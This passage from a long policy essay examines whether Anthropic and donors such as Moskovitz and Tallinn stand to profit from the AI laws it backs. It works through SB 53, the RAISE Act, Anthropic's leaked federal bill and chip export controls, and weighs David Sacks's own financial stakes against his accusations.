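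In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that further weakened state rules. The next month, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Sacks repeated his objections to state intervention (Fortune, 2026). By then he had largely got the policy he wanted from the White House, but he continued to accuse Anthropic.

### Whether start-ups pay

Sacks made the familiar argument that complying with a law costs a small company proportionally more than a large one, but he did not name a start-up that had suffered.

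Amodei replied that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He also wrote that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, and that harming them would make no sense. The exemption is the better argument, because it protects start-ups below that threshold whether they build products on Claude or train their own models. Those that train their own models are Anthropic's competitors, and a company could gain by burdening its competitors while looking after its customers.

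The exemption does not protect a start-up from every state law, though, and Sacks was complaining about all of them. If another state passed a law without an exemption, a small developer there would have to comply with it. That would count against Anthropic only if the company had supported or inspired the law, and Sacks did not connect Anthropic to such a law.

Gizmodo and 404 Media objected that Sacks, a venture capitalist with a position in the White House, was badly placed to complain about regulatory capture. Their objection is a fair reason to examine his interests as well as Anthropic's, but he could still be right about start-ups even if he is biased.

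### How the donors came into it

Neither Sacks's October post nor Amodei's reply mentioned the donors. But earlier in 2025, the hosts of *All-In* had described Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz, the effective altruism movement and Anthropic as parts of one campaign for global control of AI. After October, critics again linked the donors with the company.

On 3 November the venture capital firm a16z released an interview with Sacks. In its summary, a16z promised to expose a "regulatory capture playbook" that certain AI companies were using (*David Sacks*, 2025). Within about a week Sacks was writing about donors instead, claiming that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion to turn Americans against AI and that its backers included Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried (Roytburg, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, 2025).

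Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a technology and culture researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of AI or a halt to its development. She traced much of their money to a few donors, naming Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. She called Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest source.

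This supports the claim that the donors pay for advocacy, which their own grant records also show. But Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion total is a poor measure of their spending on advocacy, because it covers efforts to study the risk as well as to reduce it. Much of that work is technical research, as in Tallinn's 2025 grant round.

Sacks cited polls as evidence that the campaign had worked. In those polls, 83% of people in China thought the benefits of AI outweighed the harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But the two countries differ in too many ways for the gap to show what the grants achieved. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs. If the donors had paid for a campaign about extinction, more of the public's fears would probably be about extinction.

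In Roytburg's account, neither Sacks nor Weiss-Blatt showed a link between the grants and Anthropic's lobbying. Roytburg wrote that Open Philanthropy funded AI alignment research at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but identified no grant to Anthropic. Research money would not have paid for lobbying anyway, and Anthropic did not need a foundation's help because it had billions of dollars and its own lobbyists.

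A critic could look for bills that both Anthropic and the grantees worked on. Both want governments to regulate AI, so some overlap would be unsurprising. The critic would also need signs of coordination, such as shared drafts or a grant conditional on the group siding with Anthropic. Adelstein thought the groups were far more fragmented than Sacks suggested. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson said that it supported nonpartisan work to manage the risks of AI and realise its benefits. The spokesperson did not address Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic, although his shares had gone to a nonprofit by then.

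### Warnings as marketing

In April 2026 Sacks claimed that Anthropic was using fear to market its products. The *All-In* hosts had suggested in 2025 that the company's warnings tended to come at important moments in its fundraising. 404 Media, which is not sympathetic to Sacks, wrote that many critics of the industry would agree that such warnings are self-serving.

The fundraising argument is weak. Anthropic raised four funding rounds, Series E through Series H, in fourteen months, so a warning made on a random day in that period would probably have fallen within two or three months of a round.

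The warnings seem unlikely to be meant to attract customers. Kahn reported that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August 2026, partly because of demand for its coding tools. People can try those tools and see whether they work. A company buying software has little reason to prefer a supplier that calls its own product frightening, though it might prefer one with a reputation for being careful.

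Investors may be more receptive to warnings, since a technology that could transform the world sounds like a good investment. But warnings also invite regulation, which worried some investors before the listing. The warnings probably help most with recruiting. Axios thought Anthropic's position on regulation could help it attract researchers who put safety first, who are scarce and expensive to hire. The company could gain this advantage even if every warning were sincere.

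The investor Gavin Baker, an ally of Sacks, has described the effect on business differently. In August 2026 he complained on *All-In* that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI and encouraged opposition to new data centres. Anthropic needs data centres as much as its rivals do. The warnings might still help Anthropic win customers from its rivals while shrinking the market for everyone, but Sacks would then need to show that the company gains more than it loses. Amodei said that the public's distrust had deeper causes, and that AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they had promised.

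### From state laws to approval of models

As the rules at issue became stricter during 2026, the charge of capture became more plausible. In June the White House issued an executive order on AI that explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Soon afterwards it placed two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls, which critics thought amounted to licensing anyway, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Kahn described the restriction on foreign access to Fable 5 as temporary. If Anthropic's talk of danger helped persuade officials to act, it also hurt the company, because they restricted Anthropic's own products.

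The argument in July was about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A Chinese company had released one called Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a lower price. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter asking governments not to restrict such models, and OpenAI and Google soon joined them. Anthropic did not sign. Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, suggested that Anthropic was using safety arguments to protect its closed models from competition.

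Amodei replied that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open-weight models, as Quartz (2026) reported. He acknowledged that a ban "would protect U.S. AI companies from competition" but said this had never been his goal. He asked for tighter controls on chip exports and for action against distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. He also wanted mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

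This supports Sacks's accusation better than SB 53 does. All three proposals could hold back Chinese competitors, and Anthropic had just accused one of those competitors, Alibaba, of distilling its models on a large scale. Mandatory tests would apply to Anthropic too, but they might be harder on its open-weight rivals. Testers would have good reason to be stricter with open models, because a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, but can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards to it after release. Someone could sincerely argue for testing open models for the same reason, so the proposals fit Amodei's account of his motives as well as Sacks's.

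In August Amodei gave his fullest reply to the charge. He said that Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that would slow leading AI companies and help smaller competitors, usually by exempting developers with low revenue or low spending on training. He also said that whether regulation leads to capture or restrains corporate power depends on the rule.

Sacks called the idea of a regulator "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval and that China would pull ahead. The queues would also delay Anthropic's models, but the company might still benefit if only rich companies could afford the tests, as Deborah Raji had predicted about licensing in 2023.

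Kahn conceded that large companies usually find compliance easier, but thought this was a poor reason to have no rules. San Francisco regulates its restaurants, and large chains probably handle the paperwork more easily, yet the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison only partly helps Amodei, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a leading AI model.

In September Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they were worried, without asking the government for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He argued that liability for harmful products would discipline them better than an approval system. But a company that slows down alone loses business to those that do not, so it could refuse and still sincerely want a slowdown that applied to everyone.

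Sacks told CBS News that month that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). The suspicion of capture had also spread well beyond his allies. Noah (2026) argued in the left-leaning *New Republic* that AI needed regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not be left to design it (*There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*).

### The opposite criticism

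Many people who share Anthropic's fears think it does too little about them. In October 2025, while Sacks was accusing the company of exaggerating the danger, Shapira called its mission hypocritical because its existence made building AI seem acceptable. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned and said both companies cared more about beating competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026).

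On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and a group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Anthropic, they wrote, warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accused the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges, and concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

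The signatories agreed on little else. They included Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos, who wants AI development to go faster (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, wants it to stop. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*).

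The statement contradicts Sacks on the danger. He thinks Anthropic frightens people about something unlikely, whereas safety advocates such as Soares think the danger is real and that Anthropic is adding to it. But the signatories also accused the company of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation", and their complaint about branding resembles Sacks's complaint about marketing. They did not specify which regulation they meant. Someone who fears AI might call a rule self-serving because it is too weak to slow Anthropic down, while Sacks would object that it is strong enough to hurt everyone else.

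Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, has made a third complaint, that Anthropic concentrates on future catastrophes and neglects harm its models already make possible, such as fraud. According to the institute, when Anthropic amended its main safety policy in 2026, Khlaaf said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

Anthropic's warnings about AI could be true even though the company is racing to build it. Its leaders may believe that others will build it anyway and that a careful company should be among the first, much as Tallinn believed that his money would displace less careful investors. The leaders' belief is more likely to be biased than the warnings are, because it suits people who own billions of dollars of Anthropic shares and requires no sacrifice from them, whereas the warnings have lost the company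 some goodwill in Washington.

The Center for AI Safety, which has Tallinn on its board, organised the statement. Tallinn also supports Soares's institute and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose chair, Max Tegmark, signed too. There is no sign that Tallinn approved the statement or knew of it in advance. Still, people close to one of Anthropic's largest early investors publicly attacked the company on the day it set the price of its shares, which counts against the charge that Tallinn meant his grants to raise the value of his stake.

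## Whether the laws in question would make Anthropic more valuable

Critics of Anthropic and its early investors usually assume that regulation would raise the company's value, which is the fourth claim in the charge. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argued that Anthropic needs AI to remain an effective oligopoly, a market with very few sellers, unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder and Anthropic investor, similarly warned in September 2026 against an oligopoly that controls policy, and called what Anthropic and OpenAI were pushing "very dangerous", according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control* (2026). Lonsdale's Anthropic shares would gain from such an oligopoly, so his criticism is harder to dismiss than a competitor's. But an oligopoly could benefit Anthropic even if none of the laws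 it supports would help create one.

If investors value a lasting change in annual profit at 20 times its size, a law that cost Anthropic $10 million a year would lower its value by $200 million, or about 0.01% of $1.5 trillion. A law would have to add $750 million to Anthropic's annual profit to raise its value by 1%, or $15 billion. Paperwork costs too little to matter on this scale, for Anthropic or for its large rivals. The charge therefore holds only if a rule keeps competitors out of the market, delays their products or forces them to raise prices.

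### SB 1047, the California bill that failed

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it the next month. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down completely and pay for an independent audit every year. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe, with penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or 30% for later violations.

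The bill had no revenue threshold, so a start-up with no sales that spent $100 million on one model would have had the same duties as Google. Of the state measures, it was the most likely to burden Anthropic's smaller competitors. A company that wanted to raise its rivals' costs would therefore have had reason to support it.

In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic asked California legislators to change SB 1047, including by removing the state's power to penalise developers before any harm had occurred. Legislators made some of the changes, and in August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without fully endorsing it. Gizmodo's description of Anthropic as an opponent fits the July letter better than the August one. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported it.

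Amodei went over this history again in a December 2026 post, saying Anthropic had been pragmatic and had sought the strictest rules that could pass, which drew attacks from both opponents of regulation and some safety advocates, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), a Chinese report on the post. A company that softened a bill to protect itself might say the same. But in that case, Anthropic would have been protecting itself from the bill rather than using it against others.

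### SB 53 and the laws that resemble it

California tried again with SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted that, like its predecessor and New York's RAISE Act, the bill targeted only large developers of the most advanced models. The table compares the three state laws with SB 1047 and the federal rules Anthropic proposed in June 2026.

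| Measure | Developers with the heaviest duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Trained a model with over 10^26 operations, at a cost of over $100 million | Safety plan, shutdown capability, annual audit, liability for catastrophes |
| SB 53, California (2026) | Over 10^26 operations and over $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports within 15 days |
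| RAISE Act, New York (2027) | Over 10^26 operations and over $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| SB 315, Illinois (2027) | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
| Anthropic's federal proposal | Over 10^25 operations, and either over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending | Testing, disclosure, independent evaluation, security, and government power to block a model |

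SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. A developer must follow its framework, review it every year and explain any important change within 30 days. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

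Anthropic was already doing much of this work. The legislature found that the major developers had adopted such frameworks voluntarily, though some did not report consistently. The extra cost is therefore probably lowest for the companies that were already most open, which gives Anthropic a slight advantage over a less open rival. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026.

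The technology industry as a whole weakened SB 53. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after companies lobbied against them. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes an earlier version that would have required audits starting in 2030, a delay meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Instead of requiring audits, the final law only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors. So even if Anthropic supported SB 53 to burden its rivals, the final law burdens them very little.

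New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI both said they supported it, but they also asked for a federal law. The act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026).

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Anthropic had asked for mandatory independent evaluation the month before Illinois enacted the law, so this is at least one duty the company says it wants.

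Audits are the requirement most likely to favour a large company, since a smaller one spends a larger share of its revenue on them. But few developers just above the $500 million revenue threshold could afford to train a model using 10^26 operations. A chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 70 million hours, which would cost about $140 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Anthropic's main American competitors, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, can pay for audits as easily as it can.

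### Start-ups below the line

A start-up that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has some duties under SB 53 even if its revenue is below $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that every frontier developer must publish a transparency report. A small company's report covers details such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. The company must also report serious incidents and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risks. One employee could probably write the transparency report in a few days.

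Critics have a better argument that the rules may spread to smaller companies. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions of which companies it covers. Legislators also wrote that smaller companies' models might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that the state might then need further laws. A start-up that is exempt in 2026 could reasonably worry that such rules will apply to it by 2030.

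Anthropic's proposals have moved in two directions. In 2025, Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* suggested a threshold of around $100 million in revenue, or around $1 billion in spending on research or capital. By June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a revenue threshold five times as high, which would exempt more companies. But it also proposed a computing threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in SB 53, and said that a threshold based on what models can do might eventually make sense.

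Sacks attacked the lower computing threshold when Anthropic's draft federal bill leaked in October. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). At the end of November he added that the threshold was about 100 times below the 10^27 operations associated with the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

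Sacks is right that 10^25 is a low threshold. On the same assumptions about chips and rent, a training run of that size costs about $14 million, which many start-ups could afford, and the price will fall as chips improve. Within a few years the computing test might exempt almost no serious developers. But Anthropic's proposal has a second test, and it would cover only companies that meet both. A start-up with $50 million of AI revenue and $200 million of research spending would be exempt however large its models were.

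The start-ups that the proposal could still hurt are those with little revenue but more than $1 billion a year to spend on research. They include some of Anthropic's most plausible future competitors. The proposal could therefore cost a few well-funded rivals some money and delay them a little, though a company that spends $1 billion on research can afford to test its models.

### Firms that build on other companies' models

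Many AI companies never train a large model from scratch. In July 2026 Sacks gave two examples, the coding company Cursor and the start-up Thinking Machines. Both had taken Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, and trained it further on their own data, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), a report on ChinaTechNews.com.

If such a firm did well, the revenue threshold would not exempt it for long. Cursor's maker said in November 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion. Whether it has the heavier duties under SB 53 depends on how the law counts computing power. A firm that only adapts another company's model is probably exempt, though no court has yet had to decide. The law adds the computing power used in the original training run to that used in any later fine-tuning, so an adapted version of a very large model could count as a frontier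 model. But a firm is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power on the model to pass the law's threshold.

Firms that use Claude could also pay indirectly if Anthropic raised its prices to cover compliance costs, but the amount would be trivial. If Anthropic spent $10 million a year on compliance and passed it all on to customers, a start-up with a $10 million Claude bill would pay about $2,300 more.

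SB 53 gives open-weight developers the same duties as closed ones. It treats a model as deployed when its developer lets others use, modify or copy it, which includes releasing its weights. Companies choose their own safeguards, so the law does not require monitoring or recalls, which open-weight developers could not carry out. The compulsory tests that Amodei wants could be harder on open-weight developers.

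Sacks raised a different concern, that officials would treat Chinese open models as tainted by stolen intellectual property. He said this would "basically put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI. It could benefit Anthropic, because if American firms were afraid to build on Kimi, some would buy more access to Claude instead. But none of the three state laws treats Chinese models this way, and Anthropic has denied seeking a ban on open models.

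### Claude models below 10^26 operations

In December 2026 an Anthropic co-founder said that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, as Dina reported. Some of these models had been among the most capable in the world. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on LessWrong, the count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches skills such as coding. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, thought that Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 had used more than 10^26 operations, and that several earlier Opus models had used fewer.

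Under SB 53, a model below the threshold is not a frontier model, so Anthropic does not have to publish a transparency report when it releases one. The law encourages Anthropic to report serious incidents involving such a model but does not require it to. If Nesov is right about Mythos and Fable, Anthropic is still a large frontier developer and must keep a published framework, which has to cover only its frontier models. Anthropic would have had none of these duties if all its models had stayed below the threshold.

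Some critics think the 10^26 threshold is low enough to trap start-ups. The statement weakens that version of the charge, because if most Claude models fall below the threshold, a start-up could build something close to the best available model and stay outside the law. But it strengthens the version that says the law would favour Anthropic, because a threshold based on computing power favours whichever company needs the least. If OpenAI needed three times as much computing power as Anthropic to reach the same ability, OpenAI would have to report on some models while Anthropic could say nothing about equally dangerous ones.

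The advantage is too small to affect Anthropic's value much, because a transparency report costs so little. It could matter more if legislators also required expensive tests at the same threshold. For such tests, Anthropic has proposed a threshold ten times lower, which would cover many of its own models that are now exempt. A company trying to exploit its efficiency would have left the threshold at 10^26 and kept its training figures secret. By publishing its figures, Anthropic has given California a reason to lower the threshold just as the state's first review of it is due.

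### When the government acted against Anthropic

State disclosure laws have cost Anthropic much less than the federal government has. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military uses of Claude. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) argued that the Pentagon's actions were unconstitutional. Noble and McSherry work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that had filed a legal brief making the same case.

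In May the White House was divided over how to control powerful models. Sacks wanted little or no regulation, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted stricter controls on models such as Mythos, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. In June the administration placed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two policy analysts who favour light regulation, as saying that even people who disagreed with Anthropic's regulatory strategy should object to this "escalation of government intervention".

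The government singled out Anthropic only briefly. By the end of June it was also seeking limits on OpenAI's newest models, according to *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026). It lifted the controls on Mythos and Fable after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to a mid-July video accompanying *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

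The controls probably reduced Anthropic's sales, but they did not stop its growth. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to prospectus figures reported in TMTPost's *Anthropic还得继续“狂奔”* (2026). Subtracting that from the nine-month total leaves about $16.9 billion for the third quarter, more than in the entire first half. A longer ban, or one on every new model, would have done far more damage.

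These episodes suggest that a law could also raise Anthropic's value by making the government more predictable. If investors see a 4% chance that officials will arbitrarily do something that cuts the company's value by a quarter, the expected loss is 1% of that value, or $15 billion. A law that removed the danger would be worth that much to Anthropic. It would also be worth something to OpenAI, and it would not need to hurt any competitor. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that executives who had supported Trump's deregulation were by then calling the administration's improvised crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed.

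### Anthropic's draft federal bill

The draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which leaked in October and was published by Politico, fits this motive well. It would let the government block a model only if the model created a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

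Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. Both bills would require outside evaluators to assess the leading companies, and both would preempt SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. But Anthropic's draft had no standards or licences for the evaluators, who could certify themselves. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of a catastrophic risk. Companies could choose the cheapest and least demanding evaluator, and the Commerce Department would have no power to set higher standards later.

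Hashim concluded that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety. He quoted Mowshowitz's view that the company feared the government enforcing rules against Anthropic more than it worried about the government's ability to enforce them against everyone. Hashim acknowledged that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some areas, such as security and the risks of automated AI research.

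The draft was hard to reconcile with Anthropic's position in June, when its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to have more power to block dangerous models than it had under existing law or would have under any bill in Congress. The paper also called for penalties tied to a company's global revenue. Critics of the draft thought it would make blocking a model harder than it was under existing law.

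Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the draft put the June proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that a bill sent to Congress shows what its author is willing to accept. Cimino admitted that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

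This is the clearest evidence that commercial interest may have shaped Anthropic's policy, but it suggests the opposite of what Sacks alleged. The draft would have protected the company by limiting the government, and its large rivals would also have faced lighter rules. Preemption would save little money under the existing state laws because they are cheap to obey, but it could be worth a great deal if states were about to pass stricter ones.

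One of the draft's angriest critics was Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group in Tallinn's 2025 grant round. If the draft would have made Anthropic more valuable, Tallinn's grantee was working against Tallinn's own investment, which counts against the charge that donors are paying for rules to raise the value of their shares.

On 7 December Amodei conceded that the company should not have presented the text as what looked like a complete bill, and that its preemption clause was too broad. He promised to support five measures: internal risk assessments, mandatory tests and audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build its successors, and a power to hold back unsafe models. 凤凰网 reported that he wanted federal rules to serve mainly as a minimum, so that states could go further.

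A waiting period would probably cost Anthropic more than any of the state laws. It would bind the companies closest to having AI build better AI, while exempt or foreign developers caught up. The promise is easy to make while no such law is near passing. The bills Anthropic supports in 2027 will be a better test.

### Chip export controls

Stricter controls on chip exports would make it harder for Chinese developers to catch up. The controls require a government licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. Their direct cost falls on chipmakers, so they have no revenue or computing threshold for AI developers. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, has opposed tighter controls. Anthropic has asked for them for years and would lose little, since it already refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control.

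The theory of raising rivals' costs fits these controls better than it fits any of the state laws. Chinese open-weight models compete with Claude on price, and a shortage of chips makes them more expensive to train and run. The controls might also leave more chips for American buyers. If, for illustration, Anthropic keeps 40 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, it would need about $1.9 billion in extra sales a year to gain 1% in value. That is less than 3% of its annualized revenue as of August 2026, so an effect of this size is believable.

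Export controls on chips may not make Anthropic more valuable, because they also give Chinese companies a reason to design their own chips and train models more efficiently. Many people support the controls for national security reasons unrelated to Anthropic's profits, so the company's support is poor evidence of its motive.

Senator Banks's 2025 bill on chip sales would have helped Anthropic in much the same way. Banks hosted a Horizon fellow, so this may be the known case that comes closest to matching every step of the charge, though nobody has shown that the fellow worked on the bill. Congress left the bill out of that year's defence legislation.

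### Studies of regulation, and the share price

Economists have had little time to study how laws such as SB 53 affect competition between AI developers. The nearest evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European privacy law that took effect in 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites soon cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15%. Concentration among those suppliers rose by 17%, and Google gained ground on smaller suppliers. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and that launches of new apps fell by half.

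These results support Sacks's general argument that regulation can favour large companies. But the GDPR applies to businesses of almost every size, so the results are a reason to worry about AI laws without exemptions. They are much weaker evidence about a law that places its main duties only on companies with over $500 million in revenue.

Since November 2026 it has also been possible, in principle, to use Anthropic's share price to study what investors think of a law. An economist would find a day when the law unexpectedly became more likely, then compare the change in the share price with the change expected from the overall market's movement. If the shares did better than expected, that would suggest investors thought the law would help the company.

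In practice, it is too early to judge the laws' effect from Anthropic's share price. The shares had traded for only about a dozen days when Amodei made his promises on 7 December, which is too few to establish how they normally move. If they typically move 4% in a day for unrelated reasons, an effect would have to be about 8% to stand out on a single day, and detecting a 1% effect reliably would take about 64 similar events. The company's coming entry into the Nasdaq-100 will make any effect harder to isolate, because funds that track the index have to buy the shares regardless of AI laws.

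Analysts offer weaker evidence. After Amodei published a letter on AI safety in late November, the investment firm Wedbush said it did not expect the letter to change Anthropic's revenue or computing costs much in the near term, according to EconoTimes. The letter has no legal force, so Wedbush's forecast is of little use in predicting the effects of a law.

### What a 0.5% shareholder would gain or lose

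A shareholder with 0.5% of a $1.5 trillion company owns $7.5 billion of shares, about the estimated value of Moskovitz and Tuna's former holding. Suppose one rule would raise Anthropic's value by 1%, a high estimate for any of the state laws, and a moratorium on training would halve it. The table applies the formula for personal gain to both cases, for a donor who keeps the whole gain and for one who has irrevocably given the shares to a charity.

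| | Rule worth 1% | Moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Change in Anthropic's value | +$15 billion | −$750 billion |
| Change in the value of the 0.5% stake | +$75 million | −$3.75 billion |
| Donor's personal gain, retained fraction of 1 | +$75 million | −$3.75 billion |
| Donor's personal gain, retained fraction of 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Change in the charity's assets, retained fraction of 0 | +$75 million | −$3.75 billion |

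The moratorium would cost the shareholder 50 times as much as the rule would bring in. This matters for a donor such as Tallinn, who funds both groups that want moderate rules and groups that want a halt. If his grants made the favourable rule 10 percentage points more likely, he could expect to gain $7.5 million. If they also made a moratorium just 0.2 percentage points more likely, the expected loss would cancel that gain. A donor who wanted to make money this way would have to fund the moderate groups and avoid supporting anyone who might bring about a halt.

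## The accusers' financial stakes and the election money of 2026

Several of the people who accuse Anthropic and its early investors of seeking profit own shares in AI companies themselves and try to influence AI law, mostly towards fewer rules. The test that critics apply to Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn therefore also applies to these accusers, except that they would profit from weaker regulation.

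### What David Sacks sold and what he kept

Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm, and agreed to advise the White House only if he could keep working at the firm, according to SFist (2025). He became an unpaid special government employee, which let him hold both jobs.

US law generally forbids officials to work on matters that affect their own finances, but the government can waive the rule. The White House gave Sacks one waiver for cryptocurrency, dated 5 March 2025, and another for AI, which *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* dates to June. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* quotes the cryptocurrency waiver as covering "particular matters of general applicability", a legal term for decisions that affect a whole industry rather than a contract or dispute with a named company. Sacks could therefore help write rules for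 businesses he partly owned.

The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House* (2025) dates both waivers to March. It reports that, according to the waivers, Sacks had sold or was selling most of his crypto and AI assets, and the rest were "not so substantial" as to influence his work. That wording follows the legal test for a waiver, so White House lawyers had to conclude this before granting one.

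Sacks and Craft Ventures sold more than $200 million of crypto holdings, of which at least $85 million was his own, according to Weiss's *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (2025). He also sold his investments in Amazon, Meta and Musk's xAI, according to Michigan Public (2025). Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, so by selling his Amazon investment Sacks gave up a small indirect stake in the company he later accused.

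Sacks also kept many technology investments. The Times counted 708 in his disclosures and classed 449 of them as AI companies that his policies could help, according to *New report examines how David Sacks might profit from Trump administration role*. But the number of investments is a poor guide to their value, and his public filings give neither the remaining value of his AI and crypto investments nor the dates of his sales. Many software companies now call themselves AI companies, so some of the 449 may have little to gain from AI policy.

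Kathleen Clark, a specialist in government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the waivers a "sham" that lacked objective analysis. She had earlier called the crypto waiver "graft". The evidence supports the charge of a sham better than the charge of graft, since nobody has shown that Sacks chose a policy to make money.

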